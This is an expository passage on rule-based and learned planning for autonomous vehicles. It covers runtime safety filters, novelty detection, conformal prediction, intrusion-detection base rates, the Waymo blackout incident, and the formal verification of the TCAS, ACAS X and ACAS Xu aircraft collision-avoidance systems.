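Perfect information may favour written planners, because their calculations assume that the record of the scene is correct. Look tested this by giving them the output of UniAD, a learned driving system from 2023 that includes both perception and a planner. The paper kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner, so every textbook planner in this test was part of a hybrid system.

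The sixteen planners combined four ways of finding a path with four ways of timing the movement along it. The best combination first searches for a path made of arcs that the car can steer, checking that the car's whole body clears every stationary obstacle. It then adjusts steering and acceleration over the next three seconds, comparing the car's position at each moment with the positions UniAD predicts for the moving vehicles.

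The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that turns recorded drives into realistic camera images and adds other cars. Across 436 scenes, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine textbook planners scored higher and seven lower. The best reached 41.8, and its advantage varied with what the added car was doing:

| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
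| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |
| Steers at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 |

The difference was clearest with stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenes and the textbook planner hit in 13. In one run, UniAD's planner kept driving towards a stationary car 20 metres ahead and hit it after four seconds, while the textbook planner used the same detection to steer around it.

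Look considers whether the textbook planner did better only because it drove more slowly. It did start more slowly, but its gain was largest in scenes where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so caution alone doesn't explain the result. The experiment also helps to locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test can't show whether perception or planning was at fault.

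The rule-based planner did no better than UniAD's own planner against cars that steered at the vehicle. UniAD's forecasts did not predict that such a car would turn towards the vehicle, so the rule-based planner checked for collisions using the wrong positions. In the cases where it did worst by comparison, UniAD's planner had driven past before the other car arrived. A list of ordinary drivers leaves out this kind of unknown actor, and replacing the planner did not add it to the forecasts.

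The sixteen textbook planners averaged 33.5, barely above UniAD's learned planner and well below the best of the sixteen. The best result was probably not luck, because another search method combined with the same optimisation scored 41.0. But a developer who picked a textbook planner at random could easily have done worse than UniAD's. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenes and beat all sixteen.

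Look tested the swap on only one learned system, which is fairly old. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to get around a standing car. Andreas Look also co-wrote BehaviorBench, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence, although they use different simulators and planners.

### Obeying signs

A planner can reach its destination without a collision while ignoring every traffic sign. For *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for 34 signs and built 5,800 test scenes in which obeying a sign requires a decision. In some scenes, the shortest route uses a forbidden road, so the car has to take a longer legal one. In others, a line of vehicles arrives on the main road just as the car reaches a give-way sign. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

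Standard planners succeeded in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. CaRL, which did so well on Val14, reached its destination 73.7% of the time but had the lowest success rate. The rule-based IDM planners did slightly better than the learned ones but still failed in at least 90% of cases. They have a rule for following distance but none for signs, and the missing rule had the same effect as missing training data had on the learned planners.

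Smirnova and colleagues then gave each planner the missing knowledge as written constraints for the sign in the scene, such as braking before a stop line. The IDM planner rose from 7.2% to 76.9% and CaRL from 2.9% to 80.0%. They also retrained PlanT-2, a learned planner that had started at 5.9%, on successful drives by these constrained planners. It reached 72.3% with no constraints enforced while it drove.

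To check that it had learned to use the signs, they ran it on 580 scenes where the signs were still there but their meaning was hidden. Its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had not just learned to drive more carefully. In most of its remaining failures on the full test, it did not complete the route, and it broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of runs. Pedestrian crossings and roundabouts were harder, with compliance of about 81%, probably because the right action there also depends on other people.

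The written constraints were still useful to the learned planner because they produced the examples it learned from. But the tests are easier than real streets in some ways. The planner receives each sign's identity from the software, so the tests don't measure whether a camera could read a sign behind a branch. Each scene also focuses on one rule, and conflicts between rules are rare, such as when a car must cross a solid line to get around a blocked lane.

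### Intruders in a network

The choice between rules and learning has different consequences in network security than in driving, because intruders have a reason to avoid looking like any known attack, while drivers seldom try to look unfamiliar to a planner.

The traditional detector uses signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks. A signature might raise an alarm when a web request contains "../../", a sequence that attackers use to reach files outside a website's folder. It can also catch a new attack that uses the same trick, and it shows the analyst what to look for. But the detector lets through any attack that matches no signature, because it makes a closed-world assumption that anything not listed as an attack is harmless.

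An anomaly detector instead uses a model that developers fit to ordinary traffic, and it raises an alarm when something differs too much from that model. It can detect an attack that nobody has described, much as the catch-all type "other" let the car detect a driver who fitted none of its models. But it will also raise alarms about harmless activity, such as a new backup program, a viral video or an accountant working at night.

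How much this matters depends on the base rate, the share of events that are attacks. Suppose a company's network handles a million connections a day, of which 100 are malicious. An anomaly detector catches 99% of the malicious connections and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours a day.

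Catching every attack would add only one correct alarm. Cutting false alarms would help much more, but the detector could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless connections if half its alarms were to be real. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, and it holds however much learning methods improve.

Now suppose that signatures catch only 60 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag one harmless connection in 100,000. They raise about 70 alarms a day, 60 of them real, and analysts can check them all in a morning. But they miss the other 40 attacks, which are likely to include the new ones. A company can use both methods, but it still has to decide how many extra alarms its analysts can investigate to find some of those 40.

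The same arithmetic helps explain Uber's one-second braking delay. A car checks for emergencies far more often than they occur, so even a low false-alarm rate would cause frequent hard braking. On a motorway that can cause a crash, whereas a false alarm in network monitoring takes up an analyst's time.

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why researchers had published so many learned intrusion detectors while companies mostly kept using signatures. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A detector trained only on normal traffic also makes a closed-world assumption, because it has to treat everything else as suspicious. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that this produces many false alarms, and an analyst who learns only that something is unusual has little idea what to do next. They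 recommended giving learned detectors narrow tasks and a clearly described threat.

They also criticised the tests, which often used simulated traffic from the late 1990s. In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan had found that the simulated attack packets had values in one technical field that never appeared in the normal training traffic. A detector could spot the attacks from that field alone and then do badly on a real network, much as a car can drive badly if it has learned to brake when it sees its own brake light.

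Testing a written method can also reveal a weak comparison. In 2022, Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues re-examined Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of many small neural networks. They used recorded traffic from an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over cameras and other connected devices. A simple statistical check on how often packets arrived detected the infection better than Kitsune did, so success on this recording was weak evidence that a neural network was needed. The check may still not be a good general detector, since a quieter attack might not change the packet rate.

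## Checking and overriding a system while it runs

An analyst can take five minutes to investigate an alarm from an intrusion detector, but a self-driving car beside a parked van has to detect a problem, override its planner and switch to a safer action within a fraction of a second, usually without human help.

### Checking the model's assumptions

The most direct way to detect trouble is to compare the domain model's assumptions with what the sensors measure. RSS, for example, assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. If the limit is 8 m/s² and the sensors measure 9, the guarantee no longer applies, whatever kind of vehicle is ahead, and the gap may already be too short by then.

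A system can sometimes detect a wrong assumption early enough to respond. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was, but she kept walking. By comparing each prediction with her next measured position, it could have found the error seconds before the crash, even without recognising her as a pedestrian.

Such a check needs some tolerance, because measurements never match predictions exactly. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes planning software for an underwater vehicle. The software worked in simulation, where sensor readings changed only when something had really changed. Readings in the sea are noisy, so software like this constantly detects differences from its model and may keep replanning while the vehicle drifts off course. The developers had to simplify the readings before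 the planner could use them.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A learned component has few written assumptions to check, so engineers can instead score how much an input differs from the training data. One simple score is the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class. If that is only 40%, for "dog", the object may be something new. Engineers can also measure how far the network's internal signals are from those of the training examples, or train several networks and measure how much they disagree.

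Scores that estimate how probable an input is can be badly wrong. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they had trained on. Similarly, a delivery robot could look enough like a dog that a system relying on these scores would raise no alarm.

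An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. A van painted with sunflowers could get a high novelty score without requiring any change in driving. A woman looking at her phone by the kerb is a familiar sight, but she may still step into the road. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) treat novelty as relative to a particular system's knowledge, and point out that some novelties don't matter to its task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can clean the floor without any representation of a lamp's height.

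### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a stated probability of being large enough. Suppose a car forecasts where pedestrians will be in one second. Engineers take recordings of *n* pedestrians that the forecaster didn't train on, measure how far each forecast was from the person's real position, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If they will accept a miss rate of α, they use the error at place *k* in the list as the margin:

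*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 pedestrians and a miss rate of 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the car draws a circle with that radius around each forecast. A new pedestrian then has at least a 90% chance of being inside the circle.

If the new pedestrian comes from the same population as the other 99, the forecast error for her is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The 90% chance holds even with a poor forecaster, although the circles will be larger.

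However, the guarantee is an average over pedestrians. If 5% of them are children, the circles could miss every child and still meet the 90% target. The guarantee also applies to only one forecast at a time. With ten people whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one is outside their circle can be as high as 65%.

The guarantee weakens further when people react to the car. Suppose the drivers in the recordings usually kept 2 metres away from pedestrians. A car that only has to stay outside its 0.8-metre circles may pass much closer, and people may jump back or stop, unlike the people in the recordings. The errors measured on those recordings then no longer give the right margin. Engineers can make new recordings with the car driving, but the new margin will change how it drives, and people may react differently again. When Lindemann and colleagues used conformal prediction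 to plan robot paths in 2023, their proof assumed that the robot did not affect how others moved.

Gibbs and Candès published a version of conformal prediction in 2021 that adjusts itself during use. If the target miss rate is 10%, each miss moves the setting nine times as far towards caution as each success moves it back. Over a long period, about 10% of forecasts miss, even if people's behaviour changes. This helps a robot that makes thousands of forecasts a day, but it doesn't protect the first person who behaves in a new way.

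### Eight levels of novelty

The US defence research agency DARPA set up a programme called SAIL-ON to develop systems that detect novelties and adapt to them. It defined a novelty as something that violates an assumption in a system's model of the world. Its researchers sorted novelties into eight levels, which Doctor and colleagues list. The examples here apply them to the street with the parked van:

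| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | things that don't act for themselves | a ramp left across the lane |
| Agents | things that do | a delivery robot |
| Actions | what an agent does | a van that parks by moving sideways |
| Relations | fixed connections between things | a tow rope between two vehicles |
| Interactions | behaviour that affects several things | couriers throwing parcels across the lane |
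| Rules | constraints that affect everything | traffic switches to the other side of the road |
| Goals | what an agent wants | a driver who is trying to cause a crash |
| Events | changes that no agent caused directly | a burst water main floods the street |

*NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests based on the same list, calls the sixth level "environments". The list discourages researchers from testing only new objects, which are probably the easiest novelty to invent. But a system that handles one example from each level may still fail on another.

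One of the programme's test domains was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a player that looks only one move ahead, because dice and opponents quickly disrupt longer plans. It scores the position after each possible move with a written formula based on the value of its property, its expected rent income and payments, and its chance of completing a set. It also avoids moves that would leave it with too little cash.

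The formula has no fixed rents or board layout. The player reads many of these values from the current game and works out others from what happens, for example by updating the probability of each dice roll. It detects changes by comparing these values with the ones it expects.

An independent team tested the player in trials of 100 games against three simple opponents. At some point in each trial, the team changed the game and kept the change for the remaining games. The developers didn't know what the changes would be. These are the results for the standard game and the hardest changes:

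| What changed | Trials with correct detection | Games won | Best rival's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Values such as rents | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Board layout or colour sets | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| New types of property or action | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |

Better detection did not go with more wins. The player detected only a third of the hard layout changes but won more games than in standard Monopoly, probably because its formula used the current layout whether or not the player detected a change. It detected new types of property or action twice as often as its best rival, but won far fewer games. With four players, 28.9% is only slightly better than the 25% an average player would win. The formula could use a new rent immediately, but presumably had no term for a new kind of action.

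### Learning a missing step

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) tries to fill such gaps by learning. The system starts with a written plan in which every step has conditions and expected effects. After each step, it checks whether the effects occurred. If they didn't, it uses reinforcement learning to find a sequence of actions that achieves them or reaches a later point in the plan. It then returns to the plan and stores the new skill in case the same step fails again.

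The plan also guides the learning. The system earns 1,000 points for reaching a position from which the plan can continue, loses 350 if it makes the goal impossible, and loses 1 for any other step. Two of its three versions also try the failed step and any new actions more often than familiar ones.

Goel and colleagues tested the system on making a pogo stick in a simple grid world based on *Minecraft*. In the hardest case, rubber came only from a new type of tree, and the system had to stand one block away and place a tap next to the tree. Its planning language had no term for standing one block away. Ginsberg and Smith left this part of the qualification problem unsolved, but here the system learned to get the rubber without anyone extending the vocabulary.

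The best version learned this after about 28,500 steps and then succeeded in 95% of attempts. Two methods that adapted an already trained network never learned it. In another test, the system could break trees only with an axe. One version of RAPid-Learn adapted in about 2,350 steps and reached 95%. The faster of the two comparison methods needed 98,000 steps and reached 90%. The other two versions of RAPid-Learn adapted even faster than the first, but succeeded only about 85% of the time.

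Even 2,350 steps would be far too many for a car that meets a delivery robot. Learning is also easier in the grid world than on a street because the system can start again after a failure, nothing is random or hidden, and the simulator labels every new object. RAPid-Learn detects a novelty only when it makes a step fail. If a plan to pass a parked vehicle works, the system would not detect that the vehicle was an ambulance with its crew in the road.

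### Three ways to override an action

A safety filter sits between the planner and the controls and replaces any proposed action that fails explicit conditions. A program can build one kind of filter, called a shield, from a temporal logic rule such as "always no collision" and a model of how the world can change. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018.

For example, a car may be approaching a stationary vehicle on a road divided into cells. At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. A car at speed 3 with one free cell ahead will collide even if it brakes to speed 2, and a car at speed 2 with no free cells will collide even if it brakes to speed 1, so the program marks both states as lost. It then works backwards from these states. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking leaves the car at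 speed 2 with none, which is already lost, so the program marks this state as lost too. When the program finds no more lost states, it has established that a car needs at least three free cells ahead at speed 3 and at least one at speed 2.

Suppose the car is at speed 2 with four free cells ahead, and its learned policy proposes to accelerate. This would use three cells and leave the car at speed 3 with only one free, so the shield blocks it, even though it wouldn't cause a collision on this step. With moving vehicles, the program must also consider every move the model allows them, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of vehicles. If each vehicle has 100 possible positions and 20 speeds, one vehicle has 2,000 states, but three together have 8 billion.

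A control barrier function avoids listing states by using a formula that is positive while the system is safe. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, it can be the gap *s* minus the stopping distance:

*h* = *s* − *v*²/2*b*

The filter lets *h* shrink by no more than a fixed fraction *k* of its current value per second. Here, this limits the car's acceleration to *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1). Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², and *k* is 0.5. With a gap of 40 metres, it may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 30 metres it may not speed up, at 20 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake as hard as it can. The filter chooses the allowed action closest to the one the planner proposed, so it intervenes gradually.

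The formula depends on *b*, though. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs almost 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s, but a filter still set to 5 m/s² will treat 10 metres as enough.

The Simplex pattern, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, switches between two controllers. A complex one normally runs the machine, and a simpler one, whose behaviour engineers have verified, takes over when necessary. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022) uses a similar arrangement for a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. A neural network controls the throttle, and written rules hand control to a braking controller if the car would otherwise collide with the oncoming vehicle. The same rules apply during training, and each override lowers the network's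 reward, so the network learns to avoid overrides.

### One decision, followed through a filter

Mosaic, a driving system from April 2026, contains a filter simple enough to follow by hand (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, *Mosaic*, 2026). The filter assumes that every other road user will keep their present speed and direction, and rejects any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects every plan, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

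Suppose the car is approaching the parked van at 8 m/s and its planner outputs a plan to hold that speed. The car has recorded a woman 12 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side of its path, walking towards the path at 1.5 m/s. The filter calculates that she will enter the path after 1.3 seconds and that the car will reach her after 1.5 seconds. The filter rejects the plan, and the car can stop within 4 metres.

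Now suppose she is standing still, 1 metre from the path. The filter predicts that she will keep standing there and approves the plan at every check. When the car is 3 metres away, she starts running across at 3 m/s. The filter rejects the plan immediately, but the car can't stop in time and hits her at 4 m/s. The filter worked as designed, but its domain model doesn't allow for people changing their minds. If the car had already slowed to 4 m/s, as Luo and colleagues' rule requires, the same brakes would have stopped it in 1 metre.

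If she is hidden behind the van, the record doesn't contain her. The filter reads the same record as the planner, so it can't find a collision with her until she appears. A false entry may make the car brake hard for something that isn't there. A second system with its own sensors can catch some of these errors, as Volvo's emergency braking might have done in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

### Choosing between complete planners

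Mosaic also chooses between two complete planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the hybrid FlowDrive*. Each proposes a path at every step. The filter removes unsafe proposals, and a written formula scores the rest on progress, comfort, time to a possible collision and whether the car stays on the road. A log records which proposal Mosaic chose and why it rejected the others.

In one scene, another vehicle turned left across the car's path. The filter rejected both proposals, so the car braked and passed behind the other vehicle. Without the filter, it collided. Across the 1,118 scenes of Val14 with reactive traffic, Le Large and colleagues compared these versions:

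| Version | At-fault collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 92.2 |
| FlowDrive* with its own check | 25 | 93.0 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's filter | 17 | 92.4 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's filter | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners, no filter | 40 | 92.8 |
| Both planners with Mosaic's filter | 16 | 94.2 |

Mosaic's filter prevented collisions, while having two planners improved the score. Some of the safety gain comes from harder braking, though. The planners' own checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at about 4 m/s², whereas the filter works at all speeds and brakes twice as hard. The experiment changed the speed range and the braking rate together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

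Le Large and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 remaining collisions to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin just before an unavoidable crash, and two to errors in assigning blame. The other four came from the constant-speed forecast and noisy perception, which a better choice between the two planners would not have removed.

On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.1, about ten points more than either planner alone. In ten scenes with crashed cars in the way, each planner scored zero on its own, but Mosaic scored 29.8 by switching between them. RAD, the rule-based planner that can change lanes, still scored much higher, at 72. Adding a missing manoeuvre can therefore help more than choosing well between planners that lack it.

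Engineers also have to decide what happens when neither planner produces a good plan. Mosaic brakes if both proposals fail its check. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines PDM-Closed with a different learned planner and lets the learned one drive if both score poorly. That may free a car stuck behind an obstacle, but the learned planner then takes over at the hardest moments, as it does in BehaviorBench's hybrid.

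### Checks in commercial systems

Companies describe similar designs for cars on public roads. In 2024, Mobileye described a design in which a primary system makes a decision, a "guardian" checks it, and a fallback system takes over if the guardian rejects it. Mobileye also checks driving decisions against RSS. Nvidia said in January 2026 that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, its learned system does most of the driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. Waymo said in December 2025 that its learned model outputs explicit objects and road features as well as a path, partly so that software in the car can check the path.

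A three-part design is less reliable if its parts tend to be wrong on the same decisions. If each part is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together only about three times in a million. In Mosaic's tests, PDM-Closed failed the filter's check in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive* in 0.37%. If these failures had been independent, they would have coincided about once in 60,000 steps. Both planners actually failed together in 0.12% of steps, roughly 70 times as often, because a scene that is hard for one planner is often hard for the other.

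The companies describe where the checks are, but outsiders can't calculate from these descriptions how often a check overrides the learned system or how often it should have. A check that relies on the learned model's object detections, as in Waymo's description, can catch a bad path but may miss an object the model failed to detect.

### When stopping blocks the road

When a check fails, the usual fallback is to stop. On a real street, the stopped car is then in everyone else's way.

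On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025), a company blog post, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m. and that answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion.

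Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes a 5:46 p.m. text in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that a robotaxi was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire.

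SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's filing lists only 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA may have counted each stop as a separate vehicle. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Waymo states that in more than 96% of them the car resumed driving by itself, which fits SFCTA's figure of 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

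It was reasonable for each car to wait, because a car that is uncertain about a dark junction should request help before entering it, and a short wait usually does little harm. But the power failure made many cars uncertain at the same time. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people were available at any time to help Waymo's whole fleet. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrived each minute, 600 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. CBS News also reports that the cars lost their mobile connection, which Waymo's filing doesn't mention. If so, more staff would not have been enough.

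Engineers need to test the fallback with the whole fleet using it at once while the emergency continues, because a test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile service together, just when ambulances need clear roads.

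Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as having a power failure so that cars there send fewer requests. These repairs are sensible, but they address only power failures. In July 2026, robotaxis stuck in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

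Pulling over is often better than stopping in the lane, but it can be dangerous too. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the fallback was to pull over. The robotaxi dragged her about 6 metres, when staying where it was would have been much safer.

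## What proof and testing can establish

Pulling over may have been a sensible response to a side impact, but the Cruise robotaxi had not been in one. Claims about a system's safety also hold only under certain conditions. Engineers have to write those conditions down in a mathematical proof. Claims based on a record of safe driving have conditions too, mainly that future driving will resemble past driving, but they are easier to overlook because nobody has to state them.

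### The form of a guarantee

A formal guarantee has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system has this property", as in the safe-distance guarantee of RSS. Rueß and Burton outline how to prove another such guarantee for an emergency braking system. Engineers define a set of safe states and prove that braking from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. A car that starts in the set therefore stays in it, however long the drive. The proof does not help if the car starts outside the set or if the engineers wrongly included a dangerous state.

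*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a theorem about aircraft collision avoidance in a single line. In simplified form:

start conditions ∧ safe advice → [(new safe advice or no change; pilot accelerates; aircraft move)*] no collision

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and the star means that the steps inside may repeat any number of times. Everything to the left of the arrow is an assumption, and so is the description inside the brackets of how pilots and aircraft behave.

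### From TCAS to ACAS X

In 1978 an airliner and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, and 144 people died. According to Kochenderfer and Holland (2012), this led to the development of TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft now carry. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when there is a risk of collision, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Aerospace America describes the TCAS software as a long series of if-then statements. Roughly, it divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed and issues an alert when the remaining time falls below a threshold.

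TCAS has prevented collisions, but only under certain conditions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend. The other crew had a TCAS instruction to climb, but descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided about 90 metres above the Potomac in Washington. At that height, TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend because the ground is too close.

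The written logic also had the maintenance problems of a large rule base. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) calls it difficult to modify and poorly suited to new sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that more than 80% of the logic's alerts occur when the aircraft are safely separated.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, therefore sponsored a replacement, ACAS X. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft climb, descend and turn, and assigned a score to each outcome. A near-collision, in which two aircraft come within about 150 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically, has a large negative score, and an alert has a small negative score. A computer then works backwards from possible near-collisions to find the advice with the best average score in each situation, and stores the scores in a table.

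Suppose a near-collision scores −1,000 and an alert scores −1. If an alert would reduce the chance of a near-collision from 0.3% to 0.1%, staying silent scores −3 on average and alerting scores −2, so the system alerts. If the alert would reduce the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, staying silent scores −1 and alerting scores −1.5, so the system waits. People chose the scores and the structure of the model, but they did not write the individual decisions.

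Early simulations suggested that ACAS X would be 10 to 20 times better than TCAS at avoiding near-collisions once aircraft had lost their normal separation, according to Flight Safety Foundation. In a later comparison, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, issued about 60% fewer alerts overall. It alerted in 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters where it gave no alert, the aircraft converged very slowly, and simulations showed no resulting loss of safety. TCAS remained slightly more effective at medium altitudes when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system.

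### Checking 650 billion situations

Simulations cover only the encounters that a person or program generates. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead worked out where each piece of advice is provably safe and compared the result with the ACAS X table.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, closing at 200 m/s, and one pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 7.6 m/s. The proof assumes she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. She reaches the required rate in 3.1 seconds, having gained 12 metres, and needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the required 30 metres. If she takes 5 seconds to react and stays level until then, the manoeuvre takes 10.6 seconds, in which the aircraft close by 2.1 km. The advice is therefore safe only if they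 start at least 2.3 km apart, including the 150-metre margin. A pilot who takes 8 seconds to react needs another 600 metres. The real calculation is more pessimistic because it allows for the pilot accelerating the wrong way before she reacts.

Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that advice given inside these regions never leads to a near-collision. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work. The proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed.

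In 2.3% of the 648.6 billion situations compared, the table's advice was not provably safe, assuming a 3-second reaction, but some other advice was. The other 97.7% include situations where no available advice was provably safe. In one of the counterexamples, a climbing aircraft would have passed safely above a descending intruder, but ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb, which put the aircraft on course for a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began to improve.

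Many of the counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X would have changed its advice in time. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for later advice in a longer study, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots respond. They call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification of ACAS X, because it covered every point in the table but not the scores that the system interpolates between points in flight. The developers had independently found the faulty "do not climb" advice by simulation.

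*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre in any way, including the worst possible one. It proves that, from the right starting positions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This is a much stronger result than a proof that assumes the intruder flies straight, because nobody has to know what the intruder wants. The proof still limits how hard the intruder can accelerate, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

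### A neural network that turns into danger

ACAS Xu is a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system that advises turns for unmanned aircraft. Its table of advice was too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. These networks became a standard test for programs that prove properties of neural networks. A typical property is that the network always advises a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

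Such a proof covers a single decision and, like an open-loop test, does not establish what happens after the aircraft turns and the network has to decide again. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They started from every possible near-collision, worked backwards one second at a time, and checked at each step whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks.

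Searches usually found a collision within a minute, and replaying the encounter without rounding confirmed it. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back into the intruder's path. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the network's commands instantly, and the intruder flew straight, so only the network could have been at fault.

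Bak and Tran proved the system safe for aircraft flying between 305 and 366 m/s, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. At 294 m/s they found another collision in the original networks. Those networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that every later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe. It does show that calling a network "verified" can be misleading without saying which property was proved.

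Random simulation would probably have missed the collision at 294 m/s. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the relative height of the two aircraft was changing. They found about seven collisions, and the controlled aircraft was flying at 105 m/s or slower in all of them.

### What a clean record proves

Nobody can write a model of a city street complete enough to prove that a car will never hit anyone, so developers also count failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. A car that has passed 300 parked vans without hitting anyone might still hit someone at one van in 100.

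Showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of trials. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls for a failure rate of about one per 100 million hours in safety-critical systems. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

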